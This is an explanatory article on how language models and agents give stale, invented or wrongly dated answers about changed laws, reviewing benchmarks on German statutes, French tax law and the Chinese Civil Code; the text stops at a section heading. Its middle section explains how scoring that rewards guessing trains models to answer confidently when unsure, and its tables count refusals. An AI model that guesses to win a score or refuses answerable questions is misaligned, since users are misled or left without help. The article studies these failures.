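# Outdated and invented answers from AI agents when the rules change

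## How a rule change leads to a wrong answer

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, answer questions about laws, tax rules, medical guidelines and company policies, which legislatures, agencies and firms keep revising. A model learns from text that its developer collected up to some date, so it may give the old version of a rule that changed after that date or shortly before it. It may also invent a rule. The two errors look alike to the person asking, because both appear as a fluent sentence with a definite number in it. But they have different causes, so a fix for one may do little for the other.

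A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from training alone, without consulting a document. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards.

Developers commonly give a model later information in two ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up passages in a collection, such as a database of statutes, and gives them to the model along with the question. Web search does much the same with the open internet, where nobody has separated the current pages from the outdated ones.

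An agent is a language model that can take steps of its own before it answers, such as searching, reading or running a calculation. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which the agent plans, acts, takes in the result, stores it in memory and repeats.

### One deadline, six answers

Suppose a statute gives people 30 days to appeal against a benefits decision, and the legislature then cuts the period to 14 days for decisions dated 1 January 2026 or later. Two people consult an assistant. Anna's decision is dated 2 March 2026, and she asks for her last day to appeal. Ben's is dated 3 June 2024, and he asks whether the appeal he made 20 days later was in time.

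The answer in each case depends on the as-of date, the date for which one must determine the rule. Here it is the date of the decision. The governing version, the one that applies to the facts, is 14 days for Anna and 30 days for Ben, even though the 30-day rule has since been superseded.

| Kind of answer | What the assistant tells the user | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Anna has 14 days, until 16 March. Ben had 30 days and was in time. | Nothing |
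| Stale | Anna has 30 days, until 1 April. | The old rule appears as if it still applied |
| Invented | Anna has 21 days under section 12(4). | No version ever set 21 days, and there is no section 12(4) |
| Recency-biased | Ben had 14 days and was too late. | The new rule does not reach a 2024 decision |
| Blended | The period is now 14 days, so Anna has until 1 April. | The new rule, with a date worked out from the old one |
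| Refusal | The assistant cannot tell which period applies; Anna should ask the office. | Nothing false, but no deadline either |

If Anna trusts the stale answer and files on 25 March, she loses her appeal. The blended answer is just as harmful and harder to catch, because a careful reader who checks the first half against the statute will find the 14-day limit there and may stop checking. A refusal is sensible only when the assistant has no access to the statute.

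The answer "30 days" is correct for Ben but outdated for Anna, so nobody can grade it without knowing the date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) makes this point about law in general and names two opposite errors. Post-cutoff staleness is when a model applies a superseded provision after an amendment, and recency bias is when it applies the newer text even though an older version governs and is available.

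### Why the old rule comes back

The wrong answer is partly due to when a model's training text ends. If the text ends in the summer of 2025, it includes no examples of the 14-day rule being applied, so 30 days is the answer with the best support.

A later cutoff helps less than one might expect, because hardly anyone takes old pages down. By mid-2026 the web would hold many years of leaflets, forum posts and law-firm pages quoting 30 days, and only a few months of pages quoting 14. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia to measure the effect of such outdated text. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated how well various models predicted each month's text. They call the month whose text a model predicts best its effective cutoff for that source, as opposed to the cutoff its developer reports.

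The gap could be years. RedPajama, an open model, had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data, but it best predicted Wikipedia versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were from before 2023. Web crawls had picked up old copies from other sites, and the filters meant to remove duplicates had missed copies that differed slightly. Models trained on an earlier collection, the Pile, did match the date of their Wikipedia copy, March 2020, but the Pile's makers had included that copy three times. For models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the effective cutoff was earlier. All these models date from early 2024 or before, and developers may have changed how they prepare their data since then.

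Models also give outdated answers to medical questions. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews, systematic summaries of medical evidence, into questions with three possible verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. For 512 of the questions, a later review had changed the verdict. Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of these, although most of the newer verdicts date from before 2023, the year of the models' cutoffs.

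That range is weaker evidence than it seems, because random guessing among three verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time. The trend over the full set is better evidence, since average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before it. The researchers also counted how often each review's title occurs in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose data is public, and found that older reviews were mentioned more often. They suggest that this imbalance fixes the old verdicts more firmly in models. It probably does, but OLMo 2 was one of only two models that matched the newer verdicts better than the outdated ones, so it is unclear how much of the staleness the imbalance explains.

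Models also fail differently on changed rules than on wholly new ones. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorted facts into those that had stayed the same, those that had changed and those that first arose after the cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from that year, correctly answered 32% of simple questions about unchanged facts from memory, compared with 7% for changed facts and 11% for new ones. When a fact has changed, the model can repeat the old answer, but when a fact is new, it can only decline or make something up.

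### Why models make rules up

In May 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce a two-part argument, with one part for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. To produce only valid statements, it would in effect need to tell them from plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of errors in what a model generates is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid. A model can learn to make this judgment when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow no pattern, and appeal deadlines are nearly as arbitrary, since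 nothing about benefits law implies 14 days rather than 21.

The paper gives a more concrete bound for such arbitrary facts. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, because the facts seen once indicate how many others the data misses. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The same applies to a small agency's deadline that only one web page mentions.

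The proof applies to models fresh from pretraining, whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in their data. It does not show that every system must invent answers, since one that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never does.

Models still invent answers after the second stage, when developers train them further, partly to get rid of such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a model's best guess at a deadline has a 40% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.4 points on average and declining to answer earns zero, so a developer who tunes for the score ends up with a model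 that guesses.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. The same 40% guess now scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 points on average, so declining to answer is better.

Training on human ratings may also push models towards guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training rewards confidence. The argument about exams is persuasive, but it rests on arithmetic and a survey of benchmarks, which do not show how much less models would invent if the scoring changed.

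### Different repairs, and a quarrel over a word

If a developer trains Anna's assistant to decline whenever it is unsure, the 21-day answer should mostly disappear. The 30-day answer may well remain, because the training text supports it heavily and gives little reason for doubt. If the assistant does decline, Anna avoids a false date, but the assistant still needs the new statute to give her the true one. If the developer instead supplies the statute and changes nothing else, Anna gets the correct answer of 14 days. But the next question may concern something the database lacks, and the old scoring still rewards a guess in that case, as Kalai and colleagues note of search in general. Ben's problem is different because the assistant has to notice that his decision dates from 2024.

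In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) do not call stale answers hallucinations, partly because the two problems have different remedies. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the text the user supplied. If a model with a September 2023 cutoff names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. Describing a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, by contrast, is a hallucination.

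Other papers count both outdated and invented answers as hallucinations. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) lists "outdatedness hallucination" as a separate type, for statements that were once correct. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal agents, puts wrong deadlines and non-existent statutes in separate subclasses of hallucination. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the same term for both but distinguishes falsehoods that persist when the question is repeated, including those from outdated information, from random ones that vary.

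Much of this disagreement arises because people check the answer against different references. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition assumes some reference for what is true, plus a rule for settling conflicts between sources, and that an output is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false by that standard. The answer "30 days" is therefore a hallucination if the reference is the law in force in March 2026, but not if it is the training text.

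The narrower usage seems more helpful for repairing a system, because a single hallucination rate that mixes outdated and invented answers does not show whether to add documents or train the model to hold back when it doesn't know. But applying the narrower usage strictly requires knowing what was in the training data, which most developers do not publish.

### Where an agent can go wrong

An agent that searches before it answers can correct its parametric knowledge, but it can also fail at more points. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates errors made before, during and after retrieval. For rules that change, it helps to split the last stage further, which gives five points where the agent can fail.

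The agent may write the wrong search query. If it types "benefits appeal 30 days" or adds "2024" to a question about 2026, its outdated memory shapes what it will find.

**Retrieval.** A sound query can still return the wrong pages because old guides outrank the new statute. Rankings can also favor pages that merely look newer, which would help Anna and hurt Ben. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model ranked a passage higher when only its publication date was changed to a more recent one.

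An agent may retrieve the right page but misread it, for instance by taking a figure from the wrong row of a table. It may also read the figure correctly when it sees that page alone, but fail to use it when other pages conflict. Hu and colleagues found that models can retrieve the correct evidence and still not use it.

**Choice of version.** An agent that sees the rules from both periods has to pick the one that matches the as-of date. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar task on five models of the GPT-4o generation. Scores fell by an average of 48% when the question was about a past date and the supplied paragraph was about the present, and by 18% in the reverse case, so newer text misled the models more.

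The way a rule is drafted can make this step easier. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes German hospital rules whose current text still records the earlier minimums for complex pancreatic operations, which were 10 for 2022 and 2023 and 15 for 2024. A model that reads only the current version can still find those earlier thresholds. If Ben's statute simply replaces "30" with "14", he can't recover the old number from the current text.

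**Application.** After picking the right period, the agent may still count from the wrong day, overlook an exception, or reuse a date it calculated earlier under the old rule, as in the blended answer.

Lin and colleagues stress that an error in one step can also cause errors in later steps. An agent that puts the wrong year in its query may retrieve an old leaflet, read it accurately and calculate 1 April from it without error. Its final answer is then the same as that of a model that never searched. To tell such cases apart, Zhou and colleagues have their grader examine the full record of an agent's steps as well as its final answer.

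## German statutes: memory, web search and dated retrieval compared

Prior and colleagues put the same 312 questions on German federal statutes to five models several times, changing only the models' access to the law, to find out which repair works on which error. Some questions depend on an amendment newer than the model's training text, and the rest on a version that the legislature has since replaced, so the study covers both Anna's problem and Ben's. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and all are now at least a generation old.

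### Building the questions

Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable collection of past statute versions. The researchers took their texts from buzer.de, a private website that publishes unofficial consolidated versions, with amendments worked into the full text, and gives the dates on which each version was in force. They used six statutes: the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act, the Federal Building Code and the Commercial Code. They drew sections at random to try to avoid textbook examples that probably appear many times in models' training data.

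A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the questions. For the first type of question, a program picked a section with a version that took effect after 1 November 2024, the date the researchers set as the knowledge cutoff, and paired it with the version just before. Gemini checked whether the two differed in substance, for example in a deadline, an amount or a requirement. If they differed only in wording, the program picked again. Otherwise, Gemini wrote a reference answer and a short case, dated after the cutoff, that could be answered correctly only from the new text.

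In the second type, by contrast, the case dates from when an older version of the statute was in force, so the current text gives the wrong result. Nothing else in the question indicates that old law applies, so the model has to use the date.

Questions of the third type require several sections of a statute. Gemini received one section and the statute's table of contents, chose related sections and wrote a question from their current texts. It then received the historical versions and moved the case to a date when at least one of the sections had different wording. In one example, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. At the time, the Commercial Code capped such liability at €1 million. A model that applies today's cap of €1.5 million would award the full loss, which is €200,000 too much.

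Gemini produced 697 candidate questions. Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer reviewed them and rejected 385. Without that review, more than half of the benchmark's questions would have been flawed. In some of the rejected questions, Gemini had mistaken an editorial change for a substantive one, and others combined several separate questions. In a third group, the old and new versions of the law led to the same result, so the answer could not show which version a model had used. The rest had legal errors in the reference answer.

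The review left 312 questions, of which 115 are about amendments after the cutoff, 113 about a single older provision and 84 about several provisions. The researchers class 39 as duplicates, meaning they test the same amendment with different facts. They kept these to check whether models score consistently, so the set covers fewer than 312 legal changes.

### An emailed objection and a blood sample

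In one question of the first type, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another flat and emails a hardship objection on 20 February. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a letter signed by hand.

Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, because section 574b of the Civil Code required written form, meaning a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only text form, a legible statement on a durable medium that names the sender, so an email qualifies. Mieterbund (2025), the German tenants' association, lists the change among that year's reforms. If a model relies on the old text, its answer to the tenant will wrongly treat a valid objection as void.

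The new wording was already public before the cutoff, despite the label "after the cutoff". The amending act, the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), appeared in the federal law gazette on 29 October 2024, three days before the study's cutoff. A model's training data could in principle have included the new wording, but it would have contained almost no examples of anyone applying it.

The blood sample case is an example of the second type. On 3 March 2017 a police officer stops a motorist who smells of alcohol and slurs his words. The officer orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty, believing that the police may order one themselves in traffic cases. At the time, section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure left the decision to a judge unless delay would endanger the evidence, so the order was unlawful. Since 24 August 2017, a new sentence in the section has let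 the police order the sample themselves when they suspect drunk driving. A model that applies today's text therefore gives the wrong answer, that the order was lawful.

An assistant that always looked up the current statute would answer the tenant correctly but the motorist incorrectly. An assistant that knew German law well up to 2016 but nothing later would do the opposite.

### Four ways of answering

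In the first setting, the model could use only what it had learned in training. The prompt told it to act as a German legal expert, to answer solely from the legal texts provided, and to reply with a fixed sentence if they were insufficient. But this setting provided no legal texts, so a model that followed the prompt literally would have given the fixed sentence in reply to every question.

The second setting added web search. The OpenAI and Anthropic models used their own search tools and decided whether to search and what to search for. DeepSeek V3.2 had no such tool, so a script ran a Google search and pasted the resulting snippets into the prompt. DeepSeek's web results therefore show how it answered from snippets alone, without being able to look further.

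The other two settings were retrieval systems with a temporal filter. Applied to the blood sample, they work like this:

1. A regular expression, a pattern that recognizes strings shaped like dates, extracts "3 March 2017" from the question as the as-of date.
2. The temporal filter removes every version not in force on that day. The sentence added in August 2017 disappears from the collection.
3. The model names the statute that applies, here the Code of Criminal Procedure.
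4. The system selects sections from that statute.
5. The model receives their full text and answers.

The two systems differ only in the fourth step. RAG-kNN converts the question and the passages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It then takes the sections containing the six passages closest to the question. RAG-ToC gives the model the statute's table of contents and lets it select the sections.

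The filter is needed because both versions of section 81a are about blood samples and resemble the question about equally, so similarity search cannot reliably choose the right one. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that, without temporal filtering, any legal retrieval system that ranks by similarity has no principled way to pick the version in force on a given date.

### Amendments after the cutoff

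An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each answer with the reference answer. It scored the outcome, the reasoning, the legal basis (whether the answer relied on the right sections) and the version applied, each from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of the 115 answers received full marks on three of these criteria, and how many were refusals.

| Model | Setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
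|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Memory only | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| | Web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| | RAG-kNN | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| | RAG-ToC | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Memory only | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| | Web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| | RAG-kNN | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |
| | RAG-ToC | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |

Sonnet's correct outcomes rose from 24% to 87% once it had the right texts. Both retrieval systems beat memory and web search by statistically significant margins on all four criteria, and the difference between the two systems was not significant.

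ChatGPT-5.1 scored 40% from memory, against Sonnet's 24%, but this is weak evidence that it knew the current law. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so guessing would get about half of those right. The reviewers had also removed every question on which the old and new law agree, so a model that applied the old rule correctly would get the outcome wrong each time. At least 26 of ChatGPT's 40 percentage points came from answers that did not earn full marks for the version of the law. For example, an assistant might tell the tenant that the objection is valid because an email counts as writing. The result is right, but the reason was never good law, and the landlord's lawyer could easily rebut it.

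The 0% for reasoning counts only perfect scores, so it is a strict measure even though ChatGPT's average for reasoning from memory was around 0.2 out of 1. The same standard applies to the retrieval systems. With the right version in the prompt, more than 80% of answers reached the right outcome, but only about half earned full marks for reasoning. The 87% therefore overstates how often a lawyer could have used Sonnet's answer as it stood.

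Prior and colleagues write that models rarely signaled uncertainty and in most cases confidently applied superseded provisions. This is true of ChatGPT-5.1, which never refused, but Sonnet refused 22 times, on nearly one question in five. If the judge gave refusals no credit for the outcome, Sonnet was right on 28 of the 93 questions it answered, or 30%, so the refusals explain only a small part of its poor score. They are also weak evidence of how often it would decline in ordinary use, because the prompt more or less instructed it to.

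Web search should do well on these questions, since the newest page is usually the right one. It raised Sonnet's correct outcomes by 39 percentage points but ChatGPT's by only 7. ChatGPT's figures with search are close to its figures from memory in every column, so it may have seldom searched, or searched and still answered from memory. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how many searches were made.

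### Questions that an older version governs

For the other two types, the researchers switched to newer models (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). Each cell gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome and, in brackets, the share with full marks for the version.

| Model | Provisions | Memory only | Web search | RAG-kNN | RAG-ToC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One | 50% (35%) | 47% (45%) | 73% (56%) | 73% (48%) |
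| | Several | 43% (18%) | 39% (31%) | 57% (40%) | 62% (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35% (15%) | 64% (63%) | 79% (73%) | 81% (68%) |
| | Several | 26% (10%) | 64% (58%) | 74% (52%) | 79% (67%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One | 37% (12%) | 40% (15%) | 50% (48%) | 44% (47%) |
| | Several | 27% (10%) | 30% (11%) | 39% (30%) | 45% (32%) |

Filtered retrieval gave the best outcomes in every row. Fully correct reasoning was again much rarer. When a single provision was involved, Opus's reasoning was fully correct 4% of the time with memory alone, 42% with web search and 53% with RAG-kNN. When several provisions were involved, no model got above 37% in any setting.

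In the paper's table, Opus with web search beat Opus with RAG-kNN on questions about several provisions, getting full marks more often for reasoning (32% against 29%), legal basis (30% against 20%) and version. This does not quite match the paper's statement that both retrieval systems outperformed the alternatives on all metrics. A capable agent that can read beyond the six nearest passages may find sections that a similarity search misses. RAG-ToC, where the model chooses from the table of contents, beat web search on all three measures.

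DeepSeek gained the least from dated retrieval. Given texts from the right date, it reached the correct outcome on about half of the single-provision questions, which is no better than chance on those with two possible outcomes. Even when the retrieval system supplies the right text, the result still depends heavily on the model.

Another oddity is that ChatGPT-5.2 refused more questions with retrieval than from memory. From memory it refused 1 of 113 single-provision questions and 3 of 84 about several provisions. It refused 11 and 20 with RAG-kNN, and 15 and 12 with RAG-ToC. Opus refused fewer with retrieval, going from 25 and 11 from memory to at most one with either retrieval system. Perhaps ChatGPT-5.2 followed the instruction to rely on the provided texts only when it was given some.

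Prior and colleagues suggest that models reach a limit in reasoning even when retrieval is perfect. The only statistically significant drop between questions on single and multiple provisions was ChatGPT-5.2's with RAG-kNN, and most of that drop comes from questions it declined to answer. Without those refusals, its correct outcomes fall only from 80% to 75%. It may have declined some questions because the retrieved passages lacked a section it needed, and the published figures don't show that retrieval was perfect.

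### Did the models prefer the newer law?

To look for recency bias, the researchers split the older-law questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of a range from March 2005 to June 2024. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the later half. In general the advantage was only about 0.04 to 0.06, and no difference was statistically significant outside the web setting.

Prior and colleagues suggest that web search favors recent pages and so returns the current statute even when the question is about the past. That seems likely, but there is also less online about the law of 2006 than about the law of 2019. If the older text is hard to find, the same gap would appear even if search engines did not favor recent pages.

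A direct test of recency bias would give the model both versions of a statute and record which one it applies. None of the four settings is designed to do this, since the temporal filter removes the newer version and the memory-only prompt supplies neither. The authors call their evidence of recency bias mixed and say they cannot claim the bias is a robust property of the models themselves. Chinese cases have produced stronger evidence.

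### How far to trust the grades

The researchers checked the LLM judge against a legal expert, who independently scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. On a 0-to-1 scale, their scores differed by 0.12 on average, and neither scored noticeably higher overall. Their agreement had an overall kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was highest for the outcome, at 0.86, and lowest for the legal basis, at 0.55.

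Agreement also varied between settings, with kappa at 0.73 or higher for the retrieval systems but only 0.59 to 0.64 for memory and web search. The grades for these two baselines are therefore the least reliable in the comparison. Grading error of this size could not account for Sonnet's rise from 24% to 87%, but it could easily account for a five-point gap between two settings.

In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a similar study of French tax law, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre object to using an LLM judge here at all. They argue that a judge that shares the bias it is supposed to detect may accept a figure from the wrong year because it matches the judge's own memory. They instead use a program to check each answer for the right article number and value.

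The objection is fair, but it is weaker against the German study than it might seem. The judge model in that study was given a reference answer, and the published examples explain which version governs and why the other gives a different result. Of the three question types, its agreement with the expert was highest, at 0.82, on recent amendments, where relying on its own memory was most likely to cause errors. Agreement was 0.70 on single older provisions, so some errors of the kind Cymbler and colleagues describe may have gone undetected there. Their own method works because each of their answers is a number, so it couldn't be used to check whether an assistant had correctly explained why the tenant's email was enough.

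### How much the date filter contributes

The German retrieval systems supply statutes, which the memory-only setting does not, and they supply only the versions from the right date. To separate the two effects, Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of questions. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but give no figures, so their conclusion that the right period matters more than the search method rests mainly on the two filtered systems scoring about the same.

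The French study fills part of this gap. Cymbler and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than any in the German study. The 209 scored questions ask about figures in the French tax code that have changed over time, but more obscure ones than the standard corporate tax rate in article 219, which was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022.

| What the models received | Correct article and value (average of eleven models) |
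|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for the date asked about | 99.1% |
| Articles found by a search system, in the version for that date | 98.3% |

The second and third rows differ only in the version of the statute supplied, and accuracy rises from almost zero to almost 100%. This is the clearest evidence that supplying the right statute in the wrong version doesn't help.

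The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models had answered correctly from memory in four attempts, which guaranteed low scores in the first row. They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the low scores in the second row. The wording of 175 of the 209 questions revealed the article number, which makes the search easier. The search system behind the last row is proprietary, so outsiders can regrade its answers but can't run it again. The 98% applies only to questions that ask for one number from one article on a stated date, and it doesn't measure how often real tax questions are like that.

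Supplying statutes helps much less when the question doesn't depend on one changed provision. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) gave models 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law, each requiring a full legal opinion. The reference solutions are about 7,000 words long and cite 52 different provisions on average. Giving seven models the statutes cited in the reference solution raised their scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. With statutes found by an ordinary search, the largest gain was 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly.

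The two German results are compatible because they come from different kinds of questions. Prior and colleagues selected questions that the wrong version of a statute would answer incorrectly, so supplying the right version fixes most of the errors. The examination cases were not chosen for recent amendments, and much of the work in them is spotting the issues and applying the rules to the facts. An office that installs dated retrieval should expect something like the first result when a client asks about an amended deadline, and something like the second when it wants a whole opinion drafted.

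### Dates that a filter can get wrong

Every question in the German benchmark includes a date that pattern matching can find, but real users often leave the date out. If a tenant writes "my landlord says my email doesn't count", the filter has no date to extract, so the system has to either assume the question is about today or ask.

A question may also contain several dates. In the tenant's case, the notice came on 10 February 2025 and the objection on 20 February, and the filter could use either date without changing the result. But suppose the notice had come on 20 December 2024 and the emailed objection on 10 January 2025. The reference answer relies on the version in force when the tenant objected, so by its reasoning the objection would be valid. A filter that used the first date in the text would retrieve the old rule, and the model would answer from that rule that the objection was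 void. Readers would not see the mistake, because the answer would quote a genuine version of the correct section.

Better date extraction would not solve a harder problem, which is that newer provisions sometimes apply to earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that these are exceptions to the general rule, under which the applicable version of a statute depends on when the relevant events took place.

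The blood-sample rule was one of them. In December 2016 a driver in north-eastern Germany gave a blood sample without a judge's order, and later argued that the court could not use the result. The new section 81a was in force when the higher regional court in Rostock ruled on the appeal in November 2017. The court applied it to the old facts because changes in procedural law take effect immediately in open cases unless the legislature provides otherwise. Putzke and Putzke (2018), in *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen*, agree with the ruling but acknowledge a serious argument that a compulsory measure needs its legal basis before the police carry it out.

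The benchmark question covers only whether the officer's order of March 2017 was lawful, so the ruling does not contradict the benchmark's answer. But if the motorist's trial was still running that autumn and his lawyer asked whether the court may use the blood result, the newer text would apply, and a filter set to 3 March 2017 would have removed that text.

Sometimes the legislature writes the exception into the statute. The act that changed the tenant's rule also cut the time for which businesses must keep invoices under the VAT Act from ten years to eight. The shorter period applies to every invoice whose retention period had not yet run out on 31 December 2024, with a later start for banks, insurers and securities firms. A company outside those sectors that asks how long it must keep an invoice from 2018 therefore needs the 2025 version, but filtering by the invoice's date would wrongly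 return ten years. Section 14b sets the period and section 27 contains the transitional rule, so a system would have to fetch both and use section 27 to decide which version of section 14b applies.

The filter also depends on a complete collection of versions. The German study's systems searched a curated collection, and the questions came from the same kind of consolidated texts, so the governing version was always available. Keeping such a collection up to date is difficult in Germany because reliable consolidated texts are slow to appear. In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could produce these texts from the amending acts, using 908 pairs of amendments and statutes. The results were 93% to 99% similar to the correct text, but only 50.3% matched it exactly after a single amendment, and only 20.5% after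 a chain of amendments. Many of the mismatches may be trivial, but when an amendment only replaces "ten" with "eight", a text can be 99% correct and still give the old period.

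## The Chinese Civil Code: choosing the newer law when the older one governs

On 1 January 2021, a single Civil Code replaced nine separate laws in China, including the Contract Law, the Marriage Law and the Succession Law. Courts still heard disputes about earlier events, so judges had to decide in each case whether the Code or an old law applied. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* uses 51,956 civil judgments from the years around the change to test whether language models can make the same choice. Every model did far better when the new law applied than when the old one did. By contrast, Prior and colleagues found only mixed evidence of recency bias in German law.

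### Old events, old law and the exceptions

Under the basic rule of non-retroactivity, a court judges events by the law in force when they happened. The Code's last article, in China Daily's English translation, repeals the nine laws from the day the Code takes effect, but courts generally still apply them to earlier events. If a seller broke a contract in 2019, the Contract Law normally determines what the buyer can claim, even if the court hears the case in 2022.

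In December 2020, the Supreme People's Court issued transition rules, which *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2022) prints in Chinese and German. The rules contain many exceptions. The Code applies to earlier events if it serves certain aims better than the old law, such as protecting people's lawful rights. It can also apply where the old law had no provision, unless that would clearly harm a party or upset reasonable expectations. If the old law had only a general principle and the Code has a specific rule, the old law still governs, but the court may draw on the Code to explain its decision.

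The rules also cover particular situations. Suppose a man died in 2019 with no will and no living heir, and his nieces claim the estate in place of their dead mother, his sister. The Succession Law let only the descendants of the dead man's children inherit in this way. The Code extends the right to nieces and nephews, and the transitional rules let them rely on it if the estate was still unsettled at the start of 2021, even though the man died under the older law.

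The reverse can happen with guarantees. Suppose someone guaranteed a friend's loan, the contract was unclear about how long the guarantee would last, and the loan fell due on 1 June 2020. Under the Code, such a guarantee lasts six months from the due date, so it would have run out on 1 December 2020. The transitional rules let the creditor claim two years instead, because the loan fell due less than two years before the Code took effect. A creditor who first sues the guarantor in March 2021 is therefore in time, but a model that applied the Code's six-month period would conclude that the claim was too late.

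Looking this rule up online might produce the wrong answer. A law firm's English summary on Conventus Law (2021) applies the two-year period to guarantees whose parties agreed no duration. Under the Chinese text, the period for those guarantees is six months, and two years applies only when the agreement on duration is unclear.

### From judgments to a score

A judgment sets out the facts, the plaintiff's claims and the laws the court relies on. The researchers gave models the facts and claims, and used the laws the court had cited as the reference answer. They asked which provisions should apply, and requested the full name of each law with the article numbers. They supplied no answer options or documents, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The standard prompt did not indicate that the date matters.

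The benchmark, TALD-Bench, takes its name from the task, temporal applicable-law determination. It has two parts: old-law cases, where one of the earlier statutes governs, and new-law cases, where the Code does. The score, TALD accuracy, is a form of recall. It counts only laws that exist in an old and a new version:

accuracy for one case = laws named in the correct version ÷ laws the case requires

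Suppose a man died in 2018, and his widow and son disagree about how much of the family flat already belonged to her and who inherits the rest. The old Marriage Law and the old Succession Law govern the case. A model that cites the Marriage Law correctly but takes the inheritance rules from the Civil Code scores 0.5, because it has named one of the two correct laws.

If the model also cites the Company Law, which is irrelevant to the dispute, the score stays at 0.5 because recall doesn't penalize extra citations. But a model can't gain by citing both the old and new versions of a law to be safe. If it cites the Code's marriage articles alongside the Marriage Law, it also loses the point for the Marriage Law and scores 0.

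The researchers sort the mistakes into three classes. In an old-to-new error, the case required the earlier law and the model cited the Code. A new-to-old error is the reverse. In an irrelevant-law error, the model names neither version of a law the case requires. If a case requires *K* laws, each miss counts as 1/*K*, so the widow's case adds one half to the old-to-new total. If the model had left out inheritance law altogether, that half would have gone to the irrelevant-law total, and the score would still have been 0.5. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong version of a law or left the law out.

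Using judgments gives the researchers many realistic cases without having to write the answers, but the labels depend on how judges cite laws. One court may leave out a law that another would mention, so a model that cites more or fewer laws than the court did can score worse for reasons unrelated to dates. The exceptions also require judgment, since two judges could disagree about whether the Code better protects someone's rights. A court may also cite the Code to explain a decision under the old law, so a citation of the Code does not always mean that the Code governs.

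The benchmark also grades only which law a model cites, not whether it gets the legal outcome right. Much of the Code is close in wording to the laws it replaced, so a model that cites the wrong version may still tell the widow correctly what she owns. Prior and colleagues' reviewers removed questions of that kind from the German benchmark. The Chinese scores therefore measure how often models cite the wrong law, which probably happens more often than giving someone the wrong outcome.

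### The gap between old and new cases

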